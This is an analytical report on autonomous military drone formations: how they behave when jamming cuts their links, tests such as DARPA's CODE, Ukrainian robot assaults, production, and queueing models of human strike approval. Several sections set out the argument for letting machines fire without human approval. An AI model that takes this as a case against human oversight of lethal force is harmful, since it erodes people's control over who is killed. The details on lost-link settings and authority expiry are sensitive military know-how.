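Soon after take-off the network splits. A and B can still reach each other, as can C and D, but neither pair can reach the other. Each drone regularly sends a signal, called a *heartbeat*, to show that it is still working. *Resilient Coverage* (2019) describes the usual rule, under which a controller treats a robot as failed if no heartbeat arrives within a set time, and nearby robots then move to cover the gap. A jammed drone's heartbeat stops arriving just as a crashed drone's does, so A and B treat C and D as lost and hold a new auction to divide areas 5 to 8 between themselves. C and D do the same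 with areas 1 to 4.

Each pair now plans to visit all eight areas, so the formation plans sixteen visits when eight would be enough. Each drone has four areas to search instead of two, and may not have enough battery. The software's rule is still sensible, because if drones never took over a silent teammate's work and C and D really had crashed, nobody would search areas 5 to 8, where the hikers might be.

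Each pair can reduce the waste by searching its own four areas first, so that all eight have been searched by the halfway point. If the pairs regain contact then, they can compare records and cancel the remaining eight visits. If they regain contact only after each has searched two of the other's areas, they will have made four unnecessary visits.

Researchers at the University of Maryland's *New algorithms for multi-robot systems in low communication situations* describes work with a similar aim.

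The two methods in *Distributed Task Allocation Algorithms for Multi-Agent Systems With Very Low Communication* (Bapat, Bora and colleagues, 2022) work even if no message ever arrives, and improve with every message that does. As long as the machines know how many of them started, the team eventually completes every task, even if some machines are destroyed on the way. *Distributed Algorithm with Emergent Area Partitioning and Base Station's Situation Awareness* (2026) simulates patrolling robots that have no fixed plan that would need repair if some failed. The robots swap patrol records when they can, and each uses the records it has to choose where to go next. When some robots failed, the rest divided the area among themselves again.

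In a search for hikers, a duplicate visit only wastes battery power, but duplication is more serious in an armed formation. If a commander has authorised a formation to attack at most two vehicles and it splits, each half could attack two, for a total of four, without exceeding the limit in its own records. A limit on place or time still holds after a split because each machine can check it alone. A limit on the formation's total holds only if the commander divides it among the machines before launch.

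### Return, hold or continue

Ordinary drone software already offers most of the possible lost-link behaviours. PX4 is an open-source autopilot, and its *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)* describes settings for how long a drone waits after losing its data link and whether it then holds, returns, lands, shuts down or does nothing. ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe* includes an option to continue an automatic mission. The table compares three basic behaviours with a fourth that puts a time limit on continuing.

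| Behaviour | If the order is still right | If the order has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Return | The enemy can end the mission by switching on a jammer | Little harm, provided the way home is still safe |
| Hold | The machine uses up its battery and is easy to find | It does nothing new, but nobody can move it |
| Continue | The mission goes ahead | The machine acts on an old order, and no recall reaches it |
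| Continue until authority expires | The machine may stop before it has finished | It acts on an old order, but only until the deadline |

Returning is the cautious choice for civilian drones, and DeltaQuad's *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*, a manufacturer's manual, notes that many local laws require it. The manual also shows a risk of holding in place. If the pilot pauses the aircraft and the link then drops while the lost-link trigger is off, the aircraft stays where it is until the link returns or the battery runs low.

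When several failsafes trigger at once, a drone running PX4 takes the most severe action, according to PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*. A drone set to return after one failure and to land after another will therefore land if both happen. Jamming can cause two failures together, so a commander who has planned for each separately may be surprised by what the drones do.

The major's patrol in the valley shows the danger of continuing without a link. Suppose the patrol has authority to attack armoured vehicles on the road until five in the morning, and jamming cuts the link at ten to one. At one o'clock the major learns that friendly armour will use the road and sends a recall, which never arrives. For the next four hours the patrol will treat friendly vehicles as permitted targets, because its software can't tell whether the major has sent no new orders or has sent a recall that was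 jammed.

Suppose instead that authority expires one hour after the last contact. The patrol stops attacking at ten to two, so the dangerous period lasts fifty minutes. Expiry is the only form of recall that jamming can't block, because it needs only an onboard clock. But the enemy can also make the patrol stop attacking by jamming its links for an hour. A shorter limit protects more against outdated orders but makes it easier for the enemy to halt the formation.

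A recall that reaches only part of a formation can give the remaining drones more work. If drones A and B receive it and turn back while C and D are out of contact, C and D detect that A and B have gone silent and take over their areas. An expiry time loaded into every drone before launch avoids this because it takes effect everywhere at once.

### Tests in the air and in simulation

DARPA's programme Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) tested much of this several years ago. Before CODE, a drone that lost contact with its operator reverted to its last programmed mission, and each aircraft needed at least one operator (DARPA, 2019). CODE was meant to let one person command several aircraft, which would keep adapting together after the link failed.

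In a three-week test series at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, up to six real aircraft and 24 virtual ones stood in for strike aircraft. A human mission commander gave them objectives, and they then had to find and engage planned and unexpected targets behind simulated air defences, with communications and GPS denied for extended periods. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) reports that the aircraft "retained mission plan intent" without live human direction. A mission plan covers tasks and objectives, so its intent is closer to a list a drone can carry than to a commander's purpose.

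The final demonstration, in February 2019, used six real Tigershark aircraft and up to 14 virtual ones in four runs, again without communications or GPS at times. The targets and threats were virtual, and a Tigershark has about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA had in mind. DARPA announced that the aircraft met their objectives, but it gave no success rate and did not explain how the aircraft estimated their positions. It described them as sharing information with minimal communication, so the links between them carried little data but still worked. That is easier to handle than the split that sent A, B, C and D over the same ground twice. The software then went to the US Navy for further development.

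The other DARPA project, which ranked messages for narrow links, also aimed to keep uncrewed aircraft on task when operators could not reach them. Jarrod Kallberg, who managed its development at BAE Systems, told Stone that the software could propose when and how to take a shot, but that no uncrewed aircraft would have authority to release a weapon without a human check.

In 2026 the defence company L3Harris and the software company Shield AI tested a formation's response to the jamming itself. They began by connecting real hardware to a simulated environment. L3Harris (2026) reported in March that their system combined reports from several uncrewed aircraft into one picture of radio threats, which Shield AI's Hivemind software used to find safe zones and manoeuvre. In July L3Harris (2026) announced the first live flight, in which aircraft detected and analysed electromagnetic threats on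 a test range. Hivemind, on board an L3Harris aircraft called Green Wolf, sent the aircraft that followed through a safe zone without human input.

This was a real flight, and it shows that one machine's detection can change another machine's route without a person in between. It depended on the links between machines, because the later aircraft could avoid the threat only after the earlier ones had reported it. L3Harris did not say that those links or the link to the operators had been cut, and it gave neither the number of aircraft nor a success rate. The flight is evidence that the machines can avoid jamming, but not that they can work inside it.

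The most widely reported Chinese result comes entirely from simulation. *Autonomous decision-making method for integrated reconnaissance and strike operations under local observation* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents HG-STR (Heterogeneous Graph Spatio-Temporal Reasoning). Each simulated drone keeps its own map of relations between drones, targets and unsearched areas, and a memory that fills the gaps when it loses sight of something. Another component learns which information from teammates to weight most heavily, so the drones can coordinate using the few messages that get through.

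IBTimes UK's *China's Alleged 'Find And Kill Them All' AI System Sparks Fresh Concerns* reports that ten drones found and destroyed every target in a 100 by 100 kilometre area, taking 6.6 milliseconds per decision. It attributes to the researchers the claim that HG-STR is the first algorithm with the potential for a 100% kill rate. DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, warned that a perfect score reflects the simulator as much as the software. The researchers claim less in their abstract, where they report that HG-STR completed 37.14% more of its tasks than conventional rule-based methods and succeeded in 94% of tasks when the drones' radio range was extremely short.

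The 94% figure is more informative because it comes from the condition the method was built for. But a very short radio range is a milder handicap than a jammer that silences every drone at once, since drones that fly near each other can still share what they have seen. Zhang and colleagues set out to address limited sight and broken communication, not the loss of satellite navigation. A drone with an excellent memory of where a target was would still send its teammates to the wrong place if it had miscalculated its own position.

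## How close forces are to platoon and battalion scale

Drones already carry out most strikes in Ukraine. Ukrainian forces recorded 819,737 video-confirmed drone hits in 2025, according to Military Times' *Ukraine says more than 80% of enemy targets now destroyed by drones* (2026). By September 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, put drones' share of battlefield strikes at 95%, as Thomas reported in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (2026).

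Besides striking targets, a platoon or battalion holds ground, brings up food and ammunition, repairs equipment, evacuates its wounded, deals with civilians and prisoners, and replaces its losses. A formation of machines that can't do these things depends on nearby soldiers to do them.

### What machines do besides move and shoot

Ground robots have gone furthest in carrying supplies. Trucks can't safely drive the last kilometres to Ukrainian positions because drones watch the road, so soldiers used to carry supplies on foot. Bidochko reports in *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (2026) that ground robots had completed more than 100,000 front-line missions by 20 August 2026. In the 3rd Assault Brigade (a brigade combines several battalions), robots delivered 30 tons in January 2025 and 300 tons a month a year later. About 95% of the brigade's robot tasks are supply or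 evacuation and 2% are combat, but the mix varies across the army. An officer cited in The Insider's *Robots in arms* puts supply and evacuation at 47% of all missions and engineering, such as laying and clearing mines, at about 25%.

Evacuation is harder because the robot is carrying a person. Ukraine lost six robots trying to reach one badly wounded soldier behind Russian lines. The seventh brought him out 33 days after his injury, despite hitting a mine and covering 37 of its 64 kilometres on a damaged wheel, according to The Insider. Operators talk with the wounded throughout such journeys. On one trip, the wounded soldier pulled out a grenade and held it while the operators tried to calm him, a situation that a robot's instructions would be unlikely to anticipate.

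The 93rd Mechanized Brigade fitted robots with towing gear and forks to haul back broken robots and pick up fallen drones. People then repair the machines or strip them for parts.

A machine-gun robot of the 3rd Assault Brigade guarded a village crossroads for about six weeks, and Russian forces never got through. But operators sent it out every morning and brought it back every evening. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general quoted by Military Times, concluded in November 2025 from the fighting around Pokrovsk that drones can't replace a soldier holding ground. The robot's defense of the crossroads is evidence against his conclusion, but it is a single case, and the robot relied on a crew.

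Soldiers have surrendered to robots, and robots have been used to rescue civilians. In the village of Ternuvate, a robot fired on a building with Russian soldiers inside, and they came out with raised hands and lay down in front of the robot. When Ukrainian soldiers saw from a drone that a 77-year-old woman had fallen beside a road, they sent a robot with "Grandma, get in!" written on it. In both cases people watched through the cameras and decided what to do, and people are still needed to search, guard and feed prisoners.

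Maksym Vasylchenko, who heads the robot maker Tencore, said in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five ground robots a day. At that rate, a formation of 300 would have none left after two to five months unless factories replaced its losses.

People steered nearly all of these machines. According to Bidochko, most systems that their makers call autonomous follow preset routes or steer around simple obstacles, and operators make the important decisions. The head of Ark Robotics estimates that at most 1% of the technological systems used in combat are truly autonomous.

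### The attack near Kharkiv

In December 2024, Ukraine's 13th National Guard brigade, known as Khartiia, attacked a fortified Russian position near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv, using only drones and ground robots. An officer who advises the brigade put the number of machines at around 30 in The Counteroffensive's *Inside the first ever all-drone assault by Ukraine*. About half a dozen were ground robots, some loaded with explosives and some carrying machine guns. Small strike drones flew above them, one with an assault rifle attached. Large multi-rotor aircraft dropped munitions. The total is uncertain because the same account mentions dozens more reconnaissance drones, and the brigade has disclosed only "several dozen" machines of all types.

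Each drone had its own pilot. Fewer than 100 soldiers took part, including planners and support staff, so the attack needed up to three people per drone.

Preparation took days. The brigade simulated every robot's route and actions on physical mock-ups and virtual models and rehearsed the assault three times, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Conducts the First-Ever Assault Done Exclusively with Drones*. A staff officer with the call sign Shuhai said in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s First Robot-Only Assault* that the planners had to update their maps almost daily because a single rainstorm can change the ground. The assault took an hour or two. Despite the planning, one robot carrying explosives got stuck in the dirt on its way to the target, and an armed one got stuck on its way back.

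The operation was unmanned but not autonomous, because every adjustment came from a pilot. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, classifies the robots as manually operated from a distance. The pilots could understand the commander's intent and adapt to one another, as soldiers in a platoon do, while their machines received steering commands.

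The attack also did not test how such a force would cope if jamming cut its links, because the brigade lost no drones to Russian electronic warfare. Its adviser credits this to careful planning. After the robot assault, infantry rushed in and secured the position.

### Operations since then

In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position without infantry and that its defenders had surrendered. NV reported two days later that the assault had taken place in the summer of 2025. The Insider describes what may be the same operation, carried out that summer by the 3rd Assault Brigade. A ground robot blew up the entrance to a Russian shelter, and when a second approached, the soldiers inside held up a cardboard sign to surrender. Drones escorted two of them to the nearest Ukrainian position. Infantry waited about five kilometres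 away and then occupied the shelter without firing a shot. If this is the operation Zelensky meant, infantry took part but did not have to fight.

Later attacks followed a similar pattern. In February 2026 armed and explosive-laden robots struck positions held by ten Russian soldiers in Kupiansk, and Ukrainian units could then move in. In July an uncrewed boat put a machine-gun robot ashore on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, where the robot engaged targets. It had AI-assisted targeting, but its gun was a remotely operated module.

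The number of drones that use AI guidance is harder to establish. In 2024 Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million that Ukraine built that year, according to CSIS. The share has since grown. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates large-scale use of AI guidance to 2025 for short-range strike drones and to 2026 for the winged drones that attack supply convoys far behind the front. *Smart weapons*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision in use and sets a goal of equipping every front-line drone, but gives no current percentage.

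A person still chooses the target in these systems. CSIS, drawing on interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, reports that terminal guidance raises hit rates from 10–20% to 70–80%, so one or two drones can achieve what otherwise takes eight or nine. This makes individual drones more accurate but does not make them a formation.

Many units have also avoided jamming by controlling drones through cable. Fibre-optic drones now make up 70% of those Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, Vivdych reports in *20% to 70%* (2026). The Guard, which carried out the Lyptsi attack, has therefore mostly responded to jamming by protecting the pilot's link.

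### Swarm trials and the size of a battalion

Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, announced in 2026 that the Army had completed eight weeks of experiments with eight uncrewed aircraft under collective control. Two industry teams, one led by BlueBear and the other by Applied Intuition, had first demonstrated rival systems in realistic surroundings. The Army is interested in swarms mainly for tasks like reconnaissance and surveillance. Dstl did not give the number of operators or a success rate, so the trial shows that soldiers can now practise with a swarm but not how much labour it saves them.

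Other countries have flown far larger groups. In the table, the figures for the 2021 trial come from the contractor Raytheon, and those for China come from state television. The row on Ukraine's software-linked drones is based on what users told reporters in 2025.

| Group | Machines | Task | People in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Perdix trial, 2016 | 103 small drones | Fly and regroup together after release from fighter jets | No pilot for each drone |
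| DARPA's CODE, 2019 | 6 real aircraft, up to 14 virtual | Find and engage virtual targets with links and GPS cut at times | One mission commander |
| DARPA's urban swarm trial, 2021 | 130 real, 30 simulated | Search and surround buildings in a mock town | One |
| Ukrainian attack near Lyptsi, 2024 | About 30 | Assault a real position | One pilot for each machine |
| Ukrainian drones linked by software, 2025 | Usually 3, sometimes 8 | Strike real targets | About three |
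| Chinese demonstration, 2026 | More than 200 | Fly as a group and divide up tasks | One |
| British trial, 2026 | 8 | Reconnaissance | Not published |

A battalion has 300 to 1,000 soldiers, more than any of these groups. The British swarm has half as many members as the smallest US platoon, while the Lyptsi force was as large as an ordinary platoon. The American and Chinese demonstrations used as many machines as several platoons have soldiers, and reaching 300 machines would mostly take money.

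The groups differ more in what they did. The largest flew, searched or divided targets among themselves on a range, with no enemy shooting at them. The Lyptsi force combined ground robots, strike drones and reconnaissance in battle, which is closer to what a battalion does, but it needed a pilot for each machine. Software-linked drones have fought in war in groups of three to eight. No published trial combines a battalion's numbers with its range of tasks, and in none did a formation supply, repair and defend itself for even a week.

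### Doctrine, training, software and production

Military doctrine, the agreed way of fighting, lags behind the technology. A US Army assessment of the Lyptsi attack in June 2025 recommended pairing ground robots with aerial drones and giving engineer units robotic tools for breaching obstacles. Bidochko finds that ground robots are succeeding in battle well before there are standard tactics for using them in large numbers. Ukrainian practices are often specific to one unit. According to Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, Ukrainian forces have worked out how reliable information must be before they launch a mission on it, but the thresholds vary between units and types of mission, so two battalions with the same drones could follow different rules on when to attack.

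Learning to operate a drone with autonomous features takes between half an hour and a day, according to CSIS. Commanders have much more to learn, such as which limits to set before launch and when to distrust the machines' reports. Ukraine opened its first school for ground-robot operators in November 2024, and the defence ministry had certified seven private schools by mid-2026. Because these schools train only operators, an army that wants officers to command formations of machines will need something closer to a staff college.

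Target-recognition models also need continuous updates with real battlefield data to stay accurate, according to CSIS. After Ukrainian drones attacked Russian air bases in 2025, Russian crews painted their aircraft differently and laid tyres on them to confuse image recognition. Ukraine's defence ministry lets companies train models on 5 million labelled frames from the front. An army at peace has no such data, so it would go into battle with software that had not been trained on the enemy's latest camouflage.

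Factories have to make enough machines to replace those the enemy destroys. Ukraine's forces received about 3 million small strike drones and almost 15,000 ground robots in 2025, according to UNN's *3 million FPV drones delivered to the Defense Forces in 2025* (2025). Zelensky wants at least 50,000 ground robots produced in 2026. In CEPA's *Ukraine's Drone War Comes Down to Earth*, a manufacturer estimates that replacing most soldiers in front-line positions would take 150,000 to 200,000 ground robots a year, three to four times that target. Andriy Biletskyi, who leads Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps, expects a smaller change, with units that make full use of ground robots needing up to 30% fewer front-line infantry by the end of 2026, according to Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*.

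### Replicator and the Autonomous Warfare Command

The United States has struggled with both production and software. In August 2023 the Defense Department launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, chiefly to deter China. When the deadline passed in August 2025, press reports put deliveries in the hundreds. Some of the chosen systems were unreliable, or too expensive or slow to build in quantity, and officials had trouble finding software that could direct many drones from different makers at once. The software problem matters most for formations, because their drones have to work together.

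On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, the highest rank in peacetime. He criticized a purchasing system that he said can't keep up with technology (Oliverio, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, 2026). The command will have some of the powers of a military service, and each service will set up its own component of it (Myers and Tucker, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

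The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander for the Autonomous Warfare Command by 7 January 2027, and the command should reach initial operational capability, the point at which it can begin work, by 1 October 2027 (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Under the memo, the services must also create career fields for robotics, which would give officers a reason to specialise. A new command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress. If Congress doesn't act, Hegseth is expected to delegate powers he already has, according to the memo.

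The command could fix much of what went wrong with Replicator, since one headquarters would buy the machines and train people to use them. Its approved mission is to build and sustain unmanned capabilities in large numbers at low cost. That would give commanders the parts of an autonomous formation, but someone would still have to show that those parts can carry out a commander's intent after communications fail.

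### Chinese and Russian programmes

China's 2019 defence white paper predicted that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and the Chinese military has pursued drone swarms for years. In January 2026 state television presented the system in the table, in which one soldier supervises more than 200 winged drones that divide reconnaissance, decoy and strike tasks among themselves. Chinese developers say the drones can keep cooperating under jamming. China has the industry to build battalion-sized swarms, but outsiders cannot say how well they would fight, because they have seen only edited footage and simulations such as HG-STR, not results from a test against a capable opponent.

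Russia's programme is easier to judge, because its results appear on the battlefield. It links state policy with civilian developers, tests available AI tools in combat and expands what works, according to Small Wars Journal's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), which summarises a CSIS study. In May 2025, developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone with a jam-resistant homing system, according to ISW's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. Kateryna Stepanenko, who studies Russia at ISW, says that in such systems the operator usually still chooses the target and the drone then pursues it. The investigators who examined the Zaporizhzhia drone believe Russia has begun to go further than this.

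Russian ground robots lag behind Ukraine's. Researchers have documented 32 models and confirmed the combat use of at least 20, but most Russian units lost access to Starlink satellite terminals in February 2026 and went back to radio, which hills and Ukrainian jamming interrupt. Some operators have to stay near the robot, which defeats its purpose. Alexei Chadayev, who heads a Russian drone developer, also blames commanders' fear of losing expensive machines. According to The Insider, an officer in the field may find it easier to risk a soldier than a robot. Chadayev has proposed mass production to lower the price, which might make officers more willing to risk robots instead.

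### Whether concepts or reliability hold formations back

Fink and Westlake, who develop swarm software, offer one explanation for the remaining gap. They argue that NATO members own advanced drones and AI-enabled targeting systems but have not built coordinated autonomy into their doctrine, procurement and training. They report that the company Swarmer's product has supported more than 100,000 combat missions in Ukraine since April 2024. In the operation they describe, however, an operator confirms the target and decides whether to engage.

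Justin Lynch, a US Army infantryman, makes the argument without machines in an article for the Modern War Institute. He compares an ordinary platoon assault with one by independent four-person teams that follow fixed rules, such as moving towards gunfire within 300 metres and attacking from a different side than other teams. The ordinary platoon makes seven to nine decisions and passes on as many messages. If a decision takes five seconds and a message eight, this takes 91 to 117 seconds. Each independent team needs four or five decisions and two or three messages, which take 36 to 49 seconds, and it needs no radio.

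Lynch assumed those times rather than measuring them. He also accepts that such teams are worse at switching missions, calling in artillery and avoiding friendly fire. His example has a bigger weakness when applied to formations of machines, because his rules rely on soldiers to carry them out. A rifleman can tell a friendly team from an enemy one behind a hedge, the ability developers find hardest to build.

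Developers in Ukraine mostly cite reliability as the obstacle. A National Guard programmer quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* said that systems which search, identify, decide and engage without supervision are extremely difficult to make reliable at scale. An officer of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces said that AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that human pilots spotted in battlefield tests. The defence ministry's training platform detects 70% of the enemy equipment visible in video. A German developer whose model identifies Russian vehicles with more than 80% certainty expects the next version to match the best pilots, so the weakness in spotting targets may not last.

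Recognition is only part of the difficulty. Brian Streem, whose company Vermeer makes drones that navigate by matching terrain, says his neural network is "one piece of 35 other things that need to work well". If a drone needed 36 parts to work, and each worked 99% of the time and failed independently, it would work about 70% of the time. Distance adds to the risk, and an expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that an error during a 200-kilometre flight could make a drone a danger to civilians or its own side.

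Ukraine offers the best test of the two explanations. It has a shortage of soldiers, commanders who welcome experiments, and a purchasing system that lets units earn points for confirmed hits and supply runs and exchange them for new equipment. If concepts were the main obstacle, autonomous formations should have appeared there first. Instead, units quickly adopted machines that proved useful under remote control, and the number of units using ground robots rose from 117 to 230 between January and May 2026. Software that can choose and attack targets by itself has spread far more slowly in the same army, although a National Guard drone developer says both sides already have it.

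A lack of concepts for using robots explains more of NATO's position. Robots that carry supplies and wounded soldiers already work well enough for Ukraine to use them by the thousand, but most NATO armies have yet to write them into doctrine. Those armies could close that part of the gap without solving target recognition, but the resulting formations would have many machines and need an operator for nearly every one.

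## How much time human approval takes and when that matters

Requiring a person's approval for each engagement delays a formation even when the link works, because the request has to reach a reviewer, who looks at it and answers. If jamming has cut the link, the request never arrives, and the formation can't get approval however fast the reviewer is.

An army can shorten approval delays by adding reviewers, giving them clearer pictures or having the machines send fewer requests. If nobody can reach a drone, the army has to restore the link, authorise attacks before launch, or accept that the drone will hold its fire. Advance authorisation also removes the delay when the link works, which makes it tempting to use everywhere. A commander who adopts it because of jamming and keeps it when the radios are clear gives up the chance to have a person check each target.

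If a poor link lets a formation reach its reviewer for only one minute in every ten, and the formation finds one possible target a minute, about ten requests are waiting when the link opens. A reviewer who needs 30 seconds for each can answer two before the link closes. Five reviewers could answer all ten, but the oldest sighting would be nearly ten minutes old by then.

### The case from speed

Petraeus and Flanagan rely on both problems, but much of their argument would hold with perfect communications. In the essay that QOSHE reproduces, they describe the steps that take time in an ordinary strike. Staff officers work out options, the commander deliberates and gives an order, and subordinates relay it to the people piloting the machines. An autonomous formation would skip most of these steps, so it could use a brief opening before even an enemy with remotely piloted drones reacts. They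 regard any attempt to keep human control over the tempo of battle as a serious liability.

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that AI can cut the time needed to observe and interpret a situation almost to zero, but that the whole cycle still moves at a person's pace as long as a person decides. It says an enemy who lets the machine decide is faster by orders of magnitude. Hill and Gerras (2024), two professors at the US Army War College, add that delays compound. While one decision waits, the situation changes, so the next decision rests on older information and machines that should act together lose coordination. In a later essay, they quote Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose."

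The argument for letting machines fire without human approval can hold even if they judge worse than people. Suppose each enemy launcher stays in view for 60 seconds. Software that identifies launchers correctly 80% of the time and always fires in time will hit more of them than a reviewer who never makes a mistake but answers in time for only half. The launchers that escape keep firing, so the slower force also faces more of them the next day. The software will also fire at some wrong targets. How much harm this does depends on what it hits, but a commander who is losing may decide to accept that harm.

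The result in this example depends on the launchers staying in view for only 60 seconds. If they stayed in view for ten minutes, the reviewer would hit them all. Whether waiting for approval loses battles therefore depends partly on two things that can be measured: how long targets stay exposed, and how much of the time before a strike is spent on approval.

### From detection to strike

Militaries have worked for decades to shorten the time between finding a target and striking it. In the Second World War, preparing an air strike, from the first photographs to a finished target file, could take weeks or months, according to CNA's *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military ‘kill chains’*. In 1991 Iraqi crews fired Scud missiles from mobile launchers and drove off, and by the time US radar had located a launcher it could be miles away. In 2000 the head of US Air Combat Command, John Jumper,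 wanted to destroy newly found targets in "single-digit minutes", according to Vision of Humanity. The US Army's Project Convergence experiments later cut the time from sensor to shooter from 20 minutes to 20 seconds, according to Warrior Maven.

Such totals cover a whole chain of steps, of which approval is one. Captain Megan Ezekannagha, a field artillery officer, separates them in Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026) for counterfire, which means shooting back at enemy artillery. Once radar detects an enemy gun 50 kilometres away, a rocket needs about one minute to reach it. Before that, the unit must:

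- check that the detection is right (validation);
- make sure that no friendly aircraft or troops are in the way (deconfliction);
- approve the strike;
- send the data to the launcher.

At best, these four steps together take one to two minutes of the two to three minutes in total, so approval can't take more than about two-thirds of the total and probably takes much less. If the four steps took equal time, approval would take 15 to 30 seconds, about an eighth to a sixth of the total.

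Ezekannagha names validation and deconfliction as the main limits on speed. Both would remain if the army abolished approval, because a rocket can hit a friendly helicopter whether or not anyone approved the launch. Approval becomes a bigger obstacle when several headquarters have to agree in turn or when the network is bad.

A brigade of the US 82nd Airborne Division found most of its delays elsewhere. One of its soldiers describes in War on the Rocks' *The Last Mile of Pentagon Reform Runs Through the Brigade* how junior paratroopers watched drone video, wrote grid references in notebooks and read them out over the radio to one command post after another. Some units bypassed the intermediate posts, which saved time but concentrated the traffic on the people at the receiving end. The brigade spent about 3,500 working hours connecting its systems, and operators still had to correct data and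 pass target files to the guns by hand. During the 2026 war with Iran the process remained too slow for combat. Drew Cukor, the founding director of the Pentagon's Project Maven, recalls a similar imbalance among analysts. Before the project's software, he said, they spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it, as quoted in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

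The most direct published comparison of people and machines comes from three experiments that the US Air Force ran in 2025, called DASH. They measured planning time, not approval time. In the second, staff using traditional methods took about 16 minutes to produce three plans for striking a set of targets, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Some of the AI plans would not have worked, for subtle reasons such as a sensor unsuited to the weather. Major General Robert Claude concluded that a person would have to check them for the foreseeable future. The Air Force's own account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the software was about as accurate as people after two weeks of development.

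Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software had improved by the third experiment. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable. The experiment was a simulation, and organisers added the weather by hand. Military Strategy Magazine published a more doubtful assessment of language models as planners for larger campaigns, based on experiments at the US Army War College.

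Faster planning increases approval's share of the total time, even when approval itself takes no longer. Suppose a commander takes two minutes to read and approve a plan. If planning takes 16 minutes, approval is 11% of the total. If planning takes eight seconds, approval is 94% of the total and the human has become "the bottleneck", although the whole process has fallen from 18 minutes to just over two. The number of plans is a bigger problem than approval's share of the time. In the second experiment, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, too many for any commander to read.

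### What happens when requests queue

A 30-second review delays a request by 30 seconds only if the reviewer is free. When requests arrive faster than expected, they queue, and the wait can be much longer than the review.

The simplest formula for this comes from the mathematics of queues. If *s* is the average time a reviewer needs for one request and *r* is the average number of requests arriving per unit of time, the mean time from sending a request to getting an answer is

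*s* / (1 − *rs*).

The product *rs* is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. With reviews of 30 seconds, or half a minute, the formula gives these results:

| Requests per minute | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Mean time to an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 minute |
| 1.5 | 75% | 2 minutes |
| 1.8 | 90% | 5 minutes |
| 1.9 | 95% | 10 minutes |
| 2 or more | 100% | Grows without limit |

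When requests rise from 1 to 1.8 a minute, the reviewer has 80% more work, but answers take five times as long. The reviewer needs idle time to catch up after several requests arrive at once, and being busy 90% of the time, as at 1.8 requests a minute, leaves little.

The formula gives a long-run average for one reviewer who takes requests in order of arrival. It assumes that requests arrive at random and independently, and that review times vary at random around their average, with many short reviews and a few long ones. If every review took exactly 30 seconds, the mean time at 1.8 requests a minute would be 2.75 minutes instead of 5. Targets in battle tend to appear together, for example when an enemy column leaves a wood, which probably makes waits longer than the formula predicts. If three requests a minute arrive for ten minutes, the reviewer answers 20 of the 30 in that time, and the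 last one waits about five minutes for its turn.

The time per review also varies. *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component*, a 2019 survey, describes a model by Savla and Frazzoli in which the time an operator needs for a task depends on how busy the operator has recently been. In this model, the policy that handles the heaviest load gives an idle operator a new task only if recent workload is below a threshold, so a reviewer who has just cleared a backlog may need a short rest even when more requests are waiting.

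Sometimes a request for approval can't wait at all, because the target will be gone. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) gives a formula that fits this case. It covers remote supervisors who take over when self-driving cars merge onto a motorway, and calculates the share of cars that find every supervisor busy. With 1.8 requests a minute and 30-second reviews, the formula gives a miss rate of 47% for one reviewer, 18% for two, 5% for three and about 1% for four.

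Formations that share reviewers need far fewer of them. Ten such formations with four reviewers each would need 40 people. By the same formula, a common pool of 16 would miss the same 1%, because the formations are rarely busy at the same time. However, a pooled reviewer knows less about the area in an image than someone who has followed one formation all night. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2024) distinguishes between having enough supervisors for the busiest moment of the day and having enough to meet a chosen level of reliability. An army that wants a person to approve every engagement needs either enough reviewers for the busiest moment or machines that hold their fire when no reviewer is free.

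### How many machines one person can supervise

One person usually pilots only one aircraft at a time, and US civil rules forbid flying more than one small drone at once without a waiver. *GURU* (2026), which describes software for supervising teams of aircraft, attributes this limit to the attention that direct control demands. One person can't choose routes, prevent collisions and repair radio links for a whole team before the situation changes again. If the aircraft do this themselves, the person can concentrate on setting the aim and limits, handling exceptions and giving authorisations.

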